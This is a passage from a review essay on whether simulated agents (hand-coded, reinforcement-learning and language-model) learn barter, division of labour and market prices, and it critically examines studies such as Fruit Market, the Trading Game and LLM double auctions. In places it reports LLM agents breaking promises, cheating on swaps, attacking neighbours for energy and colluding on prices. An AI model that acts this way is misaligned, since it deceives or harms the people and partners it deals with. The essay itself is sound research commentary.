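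Barter poses a further problem. If an agent gives away an apple and gets a banana back only 1% of the time, it is likely to learn to stop giving before its partner learns to give back.

A common way to encourage exploration is to reward an agent for reaching situations that are new to it. Johanson and colleagues argue that this does not suit behaviour that needs close coordination, because what counts as new for each agent depends only on its own experience. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes a task in which five simulated rovers had to observe one distant target together. Rovers rewarded for their own exploration crowded into the same areas and failed, while rovers rewarded for coordinated exploration succeeded. However, the rovers shared a goal, so this does not show that such rewards would lead self-interested agents to barter.

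Agents can also learn faster by sharing a network, as the AI Economist's agents do. Sharing has its own risks, and *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether sharing only within smaller groups reduces them.

Fruit Market makes joint exploration easier by keeping offers open and accepting any compatible pair. Suppose an apple farmer and a banana farmer each hold at least three pieces of their own fruit, and each randomly picks one of the nine offers to sell it. Of the 81 possible combinations, 36 (44%) are compatible, but only nine (11%) are exactly opposite.

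Even with this help, whether agents learned to trade depended on the training method. Johanson and colleagues used V-MPO, a recent method. When they tried A2C, an older method that had worked in earlier research on social dilemmas, trade did not emerge. Eight of the 16 agents never scored above −970, which is what an agent gets if it stands still and starves. In earlier versions of Fruit Market, with smaller maps and fewer offers, A2C agents had usually traded a little, but only at one for one. A failure to trade may therefore be due to the learning method and not the economy.

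### Freer ways to trade

Johanson and colleagues next tried to give the agents more of the work of trading. They tested most of the alternatives in 14 runs with different numbers of trees:

| How agents trade | Does trade emerge? | Do prices respond to scarcity? |
|---|---|---|
| The program matches any compatible offers (standard) | Yes, in nearly all runs | Mostly |
| The program matches only exactly opposite offers | Not in 4 of 14 runs | Unreliably |
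| Agents can also accept the best offer nearby | Yes, in all 14 runs | Yes, but prices favour the side that makes the offers |
| Agents build up offers one piece of fruit at a time | In only 4 of 14 runs | No |
| Agents drop fruit or give it away | No (tested only with equal numbers of trees) | – |

Requiring exactly opposite offers makes it hard to move to a new price. If everyone trades one for one, a banana farmer that offers two bananas for an apple can't trade until an apple farmer notices and asks for two bananas. Under the standard rule, the program would have matched the generous offer at once.

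The option to accept an offer led to more swaps and a higher total reward. It also led, unexpectedly, to a split in every run, with farmers of one kind making all the offers and farmers of the other kind accepting them. The price always shifted in favour of the side that made the offers. With equal numbers of trees, banana farmers made the offers and earned almost 1,500 points per run, while apple farmers earned just over 1,000.

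Johanson and colleagues suggest that accepting is easier to learn than choosing among 18 offers. Agents that learn to accept first then face partners that have learned to ask for more. Johanson's team compares this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only take the offer or get nothing. By that comparison, accepting a poor deal can be sensible for an individual agent. The market-wide results are harder to defend, since in some runs higher apple prices went with fewer apples for sale.

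Building offers piece by piece was harder because each offer takes several actions. With equal numbers of trees, agents learned to enter what they wanted before what they would give, which avoids an accidental sale at a low price. But they made only half as many swaps as under the standard rule, and in most other settings they did not trade.

When agents could only drop fruit on the ground or give it to the nearest player, they briefly tried this, then stopped. Crockett and colleagues' human players had also struggled to discover exchange, but most groups managed it, and the players could discuss the idea with each other.

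### What the environment made easy

DeepMind (2022) wrote in its announcement of the work that agents can now learn such behaviours "without requiring a programmer to encode domain knowledge". This is true of the agents' networks, which start out random and contain no code for trading, but Johanson and colleagues acknowledge that the environment does encode such knowledge. Its rules define what an offer is, match agents whose offers fit, give priority to generous offers and prevent theft.

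The designers also gave the two kinds of farmer opposite skills and tastes. Johanson and colleagues considered a world where all agents had the same skills and the same taste for a mixture of fruit. They found that agents learn to gather everything for themselves much more easily than they learn to gather one fruit and trade.

Within these rules, agents learned to pick fruit they did not want to eat, carry it to a buyer, change their prices when fruit was scarce and, in a few cases, live by reselling, though they did not invent the swap itself.

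### Later attempts to remove the help

Several later studies kept this kind of help or added more. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) builds on the AI Economist and keeps its double auction. In *History Matters* (2026), two learning agents take turns deciding whether to help each other. After 5,000 runs, both refused. When they could also transfer money, both helped at all ten of their turns.

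Garbus and Pollack (2023) removed the offer mechanism in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their Trading Game, four agents with separate networks gather two foods, fruits and greens, from patches in the corners of a map. All four have the same skills and tastes. At each step, an agent automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it holds, earning 1 point if it eats both foods but only 0.1 if it eats one. Agents can also put down half a unit of food or pick up whatever is on their tile.

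The main addition is night, which alternates with day every 24 steps. At night, an agent can lose up to 10 points per step unless it stays within the three-by-three square of tiles around a campfire. Agents therefore spend each night close together with nothing else to do. Each usually has only one kind of food, because a day is long enough to empty one patch but not to collect both foods.

After about 10,000 rounds of training, the agents had learned to forage by day and return at night. For the next 45,000 rounds they sat by the fire and did not trade. Then they began to exchange food, very little at first, and after thousands more rounds they were exchanging close to the practical maximum. In four of five trials they settled into two pairs.

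Every pair traded the same way. The partners stood on neighbouring tiles, each put down half a unit of food, and then they swapped places to pick up what the other had left. Staying a tile apart gives an agent time to take its food back if its partner leaves nothing in return, though meeting on one tile would have been simpler.

Garbus and Pollack tested this defence by taking control of one partner and making it cheat. In every pair, the other agent took back its food. But the researchers managed to steal from seven of the eight pairs when they sent in an agent from the other pair.

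In the fifth trial, one of the two agents sharing a fruit patch tended to get in the way of trade. The agent with greens learned to leave some food for it, then traded with the other fruit gatherer while the first was collecting the food. When Garbus and Pollack prevented this gift, the interfering agent blocked the exchange. They liken the gift to tolerated theft, a theory from research on food sharing in which an animal gives up food because it would lose more by defending it.

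So agents can discover barter without a built-in swap, but only under some conditions. When the researchers reduced the maximum night penalty from 10 to 3, agents stayed out in the dark to gather both foods, traded less and earned less. With no penalty, some gave away food they could not use, but partners hardly ever gave anything back, even after ten days of training. Agents in Fruit Market meet only in passing, while the campfire repeatedly brings the same agents together. Garbus and Pollack think the campfire works because these repeated meetings let an agent respond to a partner's generosity or cheating.

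Prices in the Trading Game did not respond to scarcity as they did in Fruit Market. When Garbus and Pollack put six units of one food in each patch and four of the other, agents with the common food at first gave some of it away. Once they learned to swap, they traded at close to one for one, although there was 50% more of the common food. Garbus and Pollack do not explain why. One possible reason is a lack of competition. Most agents had a regular partner, and when the researchers kept those partners away, some of the remaining agents did not trade at all. An agent with plenty of the common food therefore had no rival to undercut.

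## Do language-model agents trade, divide labour and set prices?

Garbus and Pollack's agents trained for 45,000 rounds before they exchanged any food. A language-model agent can propose a swap in its first message because its training text included descriptions of trade. The open questions are when such agents use what they learned from that text, and whether it helps them find a price that no text could have contained.

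### Recall or emergence?

If language-model agents settle into a pattern that economists have already described, they may have arrived at it by interacting with each other, or they may be reproducing the description from their training data.

The clearest dispute over whether such behaviour is emergent concerns a simpler pattern than trade. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired language-model agents at random and rewarded both if they picked the same word or letter. Each agent saw only its own history, yet whole populations settled on one choice. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models' training data might already show how such games end. They gave 14 models the instructions ten times each and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful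 choice as the best move. Many also predicted that everyone would converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognising the game does not tell an agent which word the population will adopt. When they asked several models how many players there were, every answer was two. If agents had kept their first successful choice, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. In the experiments, small committed minorities could also overturn an established convention, which is hard to explain if the agents were following a known script.

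The reply is convincing for that game, but markets are harder because they usually have a textbook answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which the output from most models attributed their choices to published research. By contrast, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites work by the economist John Horton showing that models can handle new economic scenarios rather than just repeat past results.

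Prior knowledge therefore makes success by language-model traders harder to interpret than failure, because what economists wrote about markets may have helped the traders reach an efficient outcome but wouldn't explain why they missed one. Knowing that prices tend to converge, though, doesn't tell a trader what the price will be when the experimenter has just made up everyone's values and costs.

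### Scarce work and gifts of energy

Zhang and Shang tried to let agents choose their own economic strategy. Each of their worlds has six identical agents, which start with 38 units of energy. An agent loses 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its language model, and stops permanently when its energy reaches zero. It can earn energy only by correctly solving cybersecurity puzzles. The program offers three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents can talk, vote and send each other energy, but nobody tells them to share, lend or bargain.

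In one world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and elected leaders who chose supplies for the group, but never transferred energy. In 12 worlds with puzzles, agents made 86 transfers. Zhang and Shang conclude that without productive work, communication and a way to transfer energy were not enough to bring about transfers.

The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a single world without work, and two of the 12 worlds with work also had no transfers. All six agents in the world without work stopped because they had used up a separate quota of model calls, and they still had energy left. Zhang and Shang point out that these agents could have spared some of it. But a gift of energy would not have kept any of them running, so they also had less reason to give.

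Transfers in the other worlds averaged only 1.6 units, about half the basic daily charge. In 34 cases, though, the recipient could not have paid its next daily charge without the transfer, and in 30 of those it survived the day.

In a separate experiment, agents could still see and transfer their energy balances, but running out no longer had any effect. Agents made one transfer across four such worlds, compared with 41 in four matched worlds where energy mattered. Nearly all of this drop came from the two worlds run with GPT, where transfers fell by 39. DeepSeek agents made hardly any transfers even when energy mattered.

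The DeepSeek agents bargained over work instead. In these worlds an elected leader assigned the puzzles, and candidates could promise a puzzle in return for a vote. When energy became symbolic, the number of such promises rose by 27, and the entire increase was in the DeepSeek worlds. Some promises were not fulfilled, for example because the candidate lost. In one case, a candidate won after offering another agent a puzzle, gave the day's three puzzles to others, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

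Energy is the only good in these worlds, so agents can't barter it for something else and no price can form. The transfers are gifts and loans. Deals that swap votes for puzzles come closest to exchange, and Zhang and Shang confirmed eight completed ones in 24 worlds. Still, agents helped each other when help had consequences and nearly stopped when it had none. When the researchers removed the instruction to survive but left the danger in place, the agents went on rescuing each other at about the same rate.

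### Sharing, attacks and broken promises

Other researchers have put language models into versions of Sugarscape where agents can harm each other in ways that Epstein and Axtell's trade rules did not allow. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a grid of 30 by 30 sites where energy is the only resource. Agents can see two sites in each direction and send messages slightly further. They can move, stay, reproduce, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. Their instructions describe these actions but set no goal.

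Behaviour depended heavily on the model. In runs of 1,000 steps with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents tried to reproduce frequently and shared little.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and never shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3% of trials and never attacked. When the instructions called the situation a "game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. The percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean a fall from five attacks to one. The sample is small, but it illustrates the problem of prior knowledge well, because the new description left the food and the possible actions unchanged.

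Sharing one food is not trade, because the giver gets nothing back. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) restored both sugar and spice, with 100 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Half of the agents burn 3 to 4 units of sugar and 1 to 2 of spice per step, and the other half have the opposite needs.

When two agents meet, they chat, negotiate a swap, and then each decides whether to hand over what it promised. Under Sugarscape's original trading rule, the program carried out every deal, but here an agent can take its partner's sugar and keep the spice it promised in return, so a profitable trade depends on trust. Agents remember past partners and can revise their own rules, for instance to avoid a particular agent that cheats.

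Hsing and colleagues compared two populations, both told to exploit others. One used Qwen3-14B, and the other used the same model after extra training on examples of cooperative reasoning from a different game, in which teams choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other.

| | Ordinary model | After cooperative training |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 21.6% | 91.5% |
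| Deaths from old age, not starvation | 13% | 85% |
| Average lifespan in steps | 44.3 | 72.4 |

Both groups could describe a trade and needed one to live, so knowing about trade was clearly not enough to ensure that they traded. The ordinary model's agents failed in four encounters out of five, but these failures include encounters where the two never agreed on a swap, as well as those where an agent cheated. The agents were also told to be selfish, so their low success rate doesn't measure how often they would trade without that instruction.

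Hsing and colleagues' main claim is that one cooperative agent can win over others, but their Sugarscape comparison does not test this, because every agent in the second population had the extra training. The comparison does show that training can make agents willing to keep a bargain, a willingness that Epstein and Axtell had built in with a rule.

### A high score for specialisation

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents divide labour without central direction. The simulation runs for 30 rounds and has 18 agents, split into two clans of six and a group of six without family ties. In each round, agents form communities, make speeches and suggest work plans to each other, then decide how to split their time between three goods. All agents start with equal skill at each good in one version, while in the other each group starts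 better at a different good.

The main evidence is a "lock-in" score, which has a maximum of 1 and reached 0.972 with equal skills and 0.985 with different ones. The score does not measure the degree of specialisation, so values near 1 do not mean that specialisation was almost perfect.

Ji and colleagues define the score in two ways. One compares how an agent divides its labour with how its skills are divided, and equals 1 when the proportions match. In the equal version, an agent starts with a skill of 2 in each good, and each round its skill at a good rises by the share of time it spends on that good. An agent that always divides its time equally has a skill of 12 in each good after 30 rounds and scores exactly 1, even though it never specialised. An agent that makes only the first good ends with skills of 32, 2 and 2, and scores 0.996.

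The other definition compares an agent's skills with what it likes to consume. An agent that wants the three goods in proportions of 50, 30 and 20, and is equally good at making all three, scores 0.94. To score higher, it would have to become better at making the goods it most wants to consume, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to a division of labour.

The score also stayed high, at 0.979, when Ji and colleagues removed the parts of the agents that handle emotions, moral judgments and relationships. They conclude that stable specialisation comes largely from the language model, but the formula is at least as likely to explain the high score. Ji and colleagues also define a measure of how unevenly each agent divides its time late in the run. This would be a better test, because it would be zero for the all-rounder and at its maximum for the specialist.

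The rules give agents a reason to specialise. After 30 rounds, the specialist in the example produces about 36% more per round than the all-rounder. But each community pools its output and shares it according to members' preferences, so specialists don't need to find customers, and any division of labour would not have arisen through exchange.

According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the company Altera ran a larger simulation, with up to about 1,000 agents in the building game Minecraft, and observed specialised roles, taxes and the spread of a religion. Prior knowledge is a particular concern here because the models may have learned such roles from the many texts about Minecraft and its villages of farmers and blacksmiths.

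*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public simulation with tens of thousands of agents, which human users can steer. Agents with more education tended to be richer, with a correlation of 0.648. The designers had made study a condition for entering occupations, so this result reflects the rules more than how the agents organised themselves.

AIvilization's prices come from an automated market maker, a program that holds stocks of goods and money and changes its price after every trade. One common formula keeps the product of the two stocks constant. If the program holds 100 apples and 100 coins, the first ten apples cost 11.1 coins and the next ten cost 13.9. This kind of program raises a good's price as agents buy it, even if no agent thinks about what to charge. Fan and colleagues found that prices had occasional extreme jumps and that volatile periods clustered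 together, as in real markets. Those patterns depend on when agents choose to trade, so they are better candidates for emergence than the price response itself.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no existing system is yet a full society of AI agents, and that economic simulations are generally too small and constrained. AIvilization has enough agents, but its size doesn't help show that agents can form prices, because a formula sets them.

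### A town where the menus hardly change

EconAgent adapted the AI Economist's framework. Its language-model agents decided how much to work and consume, while fixed rules set taxes and interest rates. *Shachi* reports that in simulations of 100 such agents over 240 months, each language model produced its own pattern of behaviour.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* gives agents more control. Its 100 agents live in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. They work shifts, buy food and talk, and some own businesses and can change the prices and wages there. The town has 762 businesses and other places, whose menus list 3,981 priced items. The program accounts for every rupee, so the researchers can follow money from tourists to owners and workers.

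They compared runs in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average with runs in which six arrived every hour:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 times |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 times |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 times |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 times |
| Menu items that changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | no clear change |

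Wages rose slightly, but the rise was within the range of chance. Workers received 90% as much as businesses took in when there were few tourists, but only 20% as much when there were many. The researchers conclude that extra demand benefits business owners but not workers.

That describes these runs accurately, but it's less clear that owners considered their prices and decided to keep them. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run of roughly 28,000 actions. The researchers acknowledge that the menus were sticky by design and that they have not separated this from the agents' neglect of the tool. They suggest a simple test, reminding owners that they can raise wages, but did not run it.

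The owners may also have had little reason to change their prices. The twelvefold difference, which the paper calls a shock, is between separate two-week runs, each with a constant arrival rate, so no owner saw the rate change. A café that can serve all its customers doesn't need to charge more just because there are more of them, and real cafés rarely reprint their menus within two weeks. A shortage of food or staff would be a stronger test.

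The results also depend on the model. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. When the researchers replaced it with another small model, gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they compared changed, and median wealth fell by 23%. With both models, agents kept trying to invite others to talk, although a limit on conversations made at least 94% of these attempts fail and the agents received an error message giving the reason. Agents that do not adjust to such a message may not adjust their prices either. Results from two small models that behaved differently do not support the researchers' general claim that systems like theirs will concentrate gains in firms however capable the model is.

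Workers might not have spent higher wages anyway. In another experiment, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and after almost two weeks they still held 96.7% of the money. People typically spend 20–50% of such a windfall. Because residents spent so little, one household's gain could hardly become income for another.

### Haggling by the cent

A double auction tests price formation more directly, because agents have nothing to do but trade. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment that economist Vernon Smith ran with people and published in 1962. There are 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' private values and the sellers' private costs each run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades, but no trader knows this.

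Each market has five rounds of up to 300 turns. On each turn, the program picks a trader that has not yet traded in that round. A buyer may raise the best bid or accept the best ask, and a seller may do the reverse. Traders see all past offers and know that a round may end when it reaches a limit on orders. Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each of three models. Dispersion in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00:

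| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Dispersion, round 1 to round 5 | Efficiency in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% to 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% to 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% to 11.7% | 91% |
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% to 3.5% | – |

No group of models came as close to equilibrium as the people did. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, improved the most from round to round, while the two larger ones showed no steady progress.

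The larger GPT model did badly because its traders usually improved the best offer by only one cent and waited until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed before trading. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, the two sides need about 100 one-cent improvements to meet, but 300 turns allow only 50 for each of the six trades. Many rounds ended with willing buyers and sellers still bargaining. Gode and Sunder's random traders avoid this problem because their offers jump around, often far enough to cross the gap.

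Gemini's traders accepted deals sooner, when the gap was still about 50 cents on average. This helped them trade but left prices widely scattered.

These results are difficult to explain as recall, because the models did not reproduce the outcome of Smith's experiment, which is one of the best known in economics. However, Struski and colleagues say that longer rounds or better feedback might bring convergence. The GPT versions they used date from March 2026, and newer models may trade differently. The smaller GPT model did better than the larger one, so greater general ability is a poor basis for predicting whether newer models will do better or worse.

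### The same traders under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders the same and changed the market. Four buyers value a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The most they can gain is 120, from three trades. The figures below are averages over GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Rule | Share of the possible gain | Trades (3 is best) |
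|---|---|---|
| Call market: all submit sealed prices and the program matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Double auction: each trader has one turn to accept an offer or post one | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices and each buyer picks one | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices and each seller picks one | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The models did best when the program did most of the matching. Random pairing itself causes some of the loss, because it sometimes puts the buyer willing to pay most with an expensive seller. Even if every pair that could profit did trade, random pairing would achieve only about 84% of the possible gain on average. Gemini's 81% under this rule was close to that figure, while Claude's 33% was far below it.

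In the double auction the order reversed, with Claude reaching 81% and Gemini only 35%. GPT-5 did best with 89%, well above the 67% that the newer GPT-5.4 reached in Struski and colleagues' final round. The most notable difference between the two markets is that Chupilkin's traders had only one turn per period, so they could not haggle by the cent. Any claim about how well language models do in double auctions therefore needs to specify both the model and the rules.

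The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers posted them. In Fruit Market, by contrast, the side that made the offers got the better price. Chupilkin suggests that language models post generous offers to make sure someone accepts. Fruit Market's agents did not start with this habit, and learned from their partners' responses how much they could ask for.

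### High prices, bubbles and real goods

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated households that trade electricity in repeated double auctions. When language models controlled all the traders, sellers pushed prices above equilibrium, and their share of the gains from trade was still growing when the experiment ended.

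In experiments that Han and colleagues published in 2023, which *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* summarises, firms run by GPT-4 gradually raised their prices above the competitive level without communicating, and came close to cartel prices when they could talk. The higher prices with communication are good evidence of coordination. Some researchers interpret high prices as collusion, but high prices alone are weaker evidence, as Struski and colleagues point out, because language-model traders may fail to reach the equilibrium even without colluding.

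Results differ in markets for financial assets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* cites a 2025 experiment in which language models priced an asset near its fundamental value and produced smaller bubbles than people do. Traders in such experiments usually know what the asset will pay out, so each can work out its value alone. In Smith's market, no trader can work out the equilibrium price alone, because it depends on the private values and costs of all the others.

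Language models have also traded real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on the company's model Claude spent a week buying and selling goods for employees in its San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and the agents then haggled on Slack. They closed 186 deals, according to *Guardrails Between Agents*. People whose agents used stronger models got better terms, and those with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage.

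The agents had instructions to trade and a marketplace to do it in, so the deals were no surprise. Because the employees were selling personal belongings, it is also hard to say whether a common price was forming. But the difference in deal terms matters for any economy that mixes models. A seller in Project Deal could do worse because of the model that bargained for them, not just because of whom they happened to meet, as with the twins in Sugarscape.

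## How do hand-coded and learned economies compare?

The table below compares five of the economies described so far. The first two have hand-coded agents and the next two have agents trained by reinforcement learning. The last is the version of Sugarscape that Hsing and colleagues built for language-model agents.

| Economy | Goods and skills supplied | How a trade happens | What sets the price | Money | What the agents produced |
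|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape | Sugar and spice; random needs and vision | The program swaps goods between neighbours | A formula | None | An average price near equilibrium |
| Farmers and miners | Food and gold; random skill at each job | Daily auction | The auction, from bids that follow a formula | Gold | A split into two jobs; large price cycles |
| Gather-Trade-Build | Wood, stone and houses; unequal pay for building | Order book covering the whole map | The agents' own bids and asks | Coins | Builders and gatherers; prices for materials |
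| Fruit Market | Apples and bananas; opposite skills and tastes | The program swaps fruit when nearby offers match | The agents' choice among 18 offers | None | Barter; prices that reflect scarcity; a few merchants |
| Language-model Sugarscape | Sugar and spice; two groups with opposite needs | Agents negotiate, then each decides whether to deliver | Negotiation | None | Completed swaps and failed ones, in proportions that depended on training |

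Designers further down the table left more of the trading to the agents. But all of them supplied the goods and a reason to exchange them, and none of these five populations invented money.

### Tracing a result to its cause

In a hand-coded economy, a modeller can change one line of the program and run it again. When LiCalzi and colleagues stopped trades from clearing the order book, their random traders' efficiency fell by almost half. Nothing else had changed, so removing that rule caused the drop.

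Researchers can experiment on learned economies too, but the results are harder to interpret. When Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty for hunger from Fruit Market, trade almost disappeared. But they had to train new agents to find this out, and those agents may have differed from the old ones in other ways. The experiment shows that the penalty helps trade emerge, but not how a trained agent decides what to offer. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues write that the economies in the AI Economist are too complex for anyone to give an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax schedules.

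Struski and colleagues compared the words that Gemini's traders used in their written reasoning. Words like "strategic" and "maximize" were typical when a trader was improving an offer slightly, and words like "immediate" and "secure" were typical when it accepted a deal. This fits a shift from seeking profit to ensuring a trade, but the researchers call it only suggestive, because the written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind the decision.

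*Shachi* takes a more experimental approach, dividing an agent into a language model, a description of the agent's identity, a memory and a set of tools so that researchers can change one part at a time. In one experiment, agents that carried their memories into a new environment behaved differently there. With this method, researchers can trace a difference in behavior to the memory, but not to how the language model used it.

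### When the rules of the economy change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to predict the effects of new policies. Modellers had fitted them to past behaviour, but people choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so a new policy can change the patterns on which the prediction relies. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

For example, suppose a modeller observes that a rich, untaxed builder in Gather-Trade-Build pays up to 13 coins for a pair of materials, and writes this down as a rule. If the modeller uses the rule to predict the effect of a 40% tax, the simulated builder still pays up to 13 coins, so the gatherers' incomes appear safe. But by the earlier calculation, a builder that responded to the tax would pay only about 9.

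The critique applies to some hand-coded rules more than others. In Steiglitz and colleagues' model, agents compare what they could earn from farming and from mining. If a government took half of all the gold, the modeller could put after-tax earnings into the comparison, and agents would switch jobs accordingly. A rule that made 40% of agents miners would not adjust to the tax.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can have the same problem as hand-coded ones, because a trained network is also a fixed rule once training stops. Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, point out that most models with learned agents need retraining when conditions change. They instead let the agents observe the conditions that might change, and vary those conditions during training. In one test, households saw the current tax rates before choosing how much to work and save, while a simulated government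 learned which rates to set. Social welfare was higher than in an untaxed economy, but the test does not show how wrong a model with fixed behaviour would have been.

Evans and colleagues credit the AI Economist as the main inspiration for this design. Zheng and colleagues say that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". For income tax rates this is largely right, because the agents see the rates and have trained under many different ones. But they have never encountered a tax on wood or a ban on trading, so predicting their response to either would require more training. Retraining still has an advantage over rewriting a rule by hand, because the modeller only has to know the agents' goals, not how they will pursue them.

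*ABIDES-Economist* (2024) addresses a related problem by letting every type of agent learn. If only households learn while firms and the central bank follow fixed rules, the model still leaves out how firms and the bank would react to the households.

Language-model agents can adapt without retraining if someone tells them what has changed. Lotfi and colleagues tested this in their electricity market, where households can always buy from the grid at 20 cents and sell to it at 10. One third of the traders bid at random between those prices, one third used a language model, and the rest used a simple learner that tracks the average reward from each possible bid and mostly repeats the best one. The learner and the language model did about equally well. Lotfi and colleagues then raised both grid prices by 7 cents and allowed no further training. The learner fell behind even the random traders,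 while the language model did about as well as before.

The comparison favours the language model because its prompt includes the grid prices, which the learner never sees. The random traders also drew from the new range immediately. A buyer that had learned to bid 16 cents, however, would be below the new minimum of 17. If the learner had chosen positions within the range, such as "60% of the way up", instead of fixed amounts, its bids would have risen by 7 cents without further learning.

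### What a run costs

A Sugarscape agent needs no training and compares at most 24 other sites when choosing a move, so it is practical to run a model many times under different settings. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026), for example, uses a Sugarscape with pollution to demonstrate statistical methods for optimising a policy and measuring how sensitive its effects are.

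Learned agents need most of their computing before the experiment starts. The 16 agents in one Fruit Market population took about 12.8 billion steps between them during training, and Johanson and colleagues trained a new population for each change in the number of trees. Training can also take much less computing. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024), firms learned over 100 runs of 5,000 steps each. They could learn this quickly because each firm stores what it has learned in a small table instead of a neural network.

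Experimenters who use language models as agents don't have to train them, but they must run a model for every decision. Hsing and colleagues ran 100 agents for 100 steps, or at most 10,000 agent-steps, less than a millionth of the Fruit Market total. But each step can involve several calls to a large model, for moving, negotiating and reflecting. Struski and colleagues' three sets of double auctions allowed up to 45,000 turns in total, even though the market had only 22 traders.

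### Seeds, training methods and prompts

All these simulations depend partly on chance, but those that need less computing can be repeated more often. Howitt and Clower ran their economy of shops 6,000 times, while Zheng and colleagues trained their main tax systems with ten random seeds each. Ten runs are enough to detect a large average difference, but too few to estimate how often a rare outcome occurs. The merchants in Fruit Market are even harder to judge because the detailed comparison of their earnings comes from a single trained population.

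Hand-coded models can depend on details that nobody thought to report. Kehoe, for example, found gaps in Sugarscape's published rules. But once someone writes these details down, another programmer can reproduce them exactly.

Training adds a more serious ambiguity about why agents don't trade. A hand-coded trader always takes a deal that its rule identifies as good. When learned agents don't trade, they may have nothing to gain from it, or training may have failed to teach them to make beneficial trades, as happened with an older method in Fruit Market.

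Language-model agents avoid this problem, but their behaviour depends on the prompt's wording and the choice of model. Masumori and Ikegami changed how often GPT-4o attacked its neighbour by calling the situation a game. Chupilkin adds that companies may update their models, so an exact repeat of an experiment may give different numbers. A researcher who uses a model with published weights can keep a copy and repeat the experiment on the same version.

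### How closely do the agents resemble people?

Researchers validate a simulation by comparing it with outside evidence, such as market data or an experiment with people. A model can match that evidence on one outcome and not on another. Gode and Sunder's random traders were as efficient as students, but their prices were not as steady. It took Gjerstad and Shachat's simple learners to match the steadiness. So agents can closely resemble people in one respect without being sophisticated.

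Reinforcement learning trains agents to earn reward, which is a different goal from behaving like people. Zheng and colleagues say they model only rational behaviour. When they tested their taxes with human players, the players blocked each other's access to materials, which the trained agents had not done.

Struski and colleagues found some odd habits in their language-model traders, although models that learn from human writing might be expected to behave more like people. Buyers and sellers behaved differently even though the market is symmetrical. With GPT-5.4 mini, over 90% of the sellers' improved offers moved by one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' moved by more than 25 cents. With the larger GPT-5.4, the side that opened second almost always offered its own limit, which left it no profit if the offer was accepted. It had no reason to give up so much, because it could have opened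 with a more profitable offer and adjusted later.

Struski and colleagues conclude that researchers should check language-model agents against human results before using them in place of people. They cite another study in which larger models traded less like humans, so a more capable model may not be a better stand-in.

The evidence is more encouraging in some other cases. In *Shachi*, a simulated US tariff shock led the agents to move the market in the same direction as the real one. Matching the direction is a weaker test than matching the size or timing of the change, since a market can move only up or down.

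### Does growing a pattern explain it?

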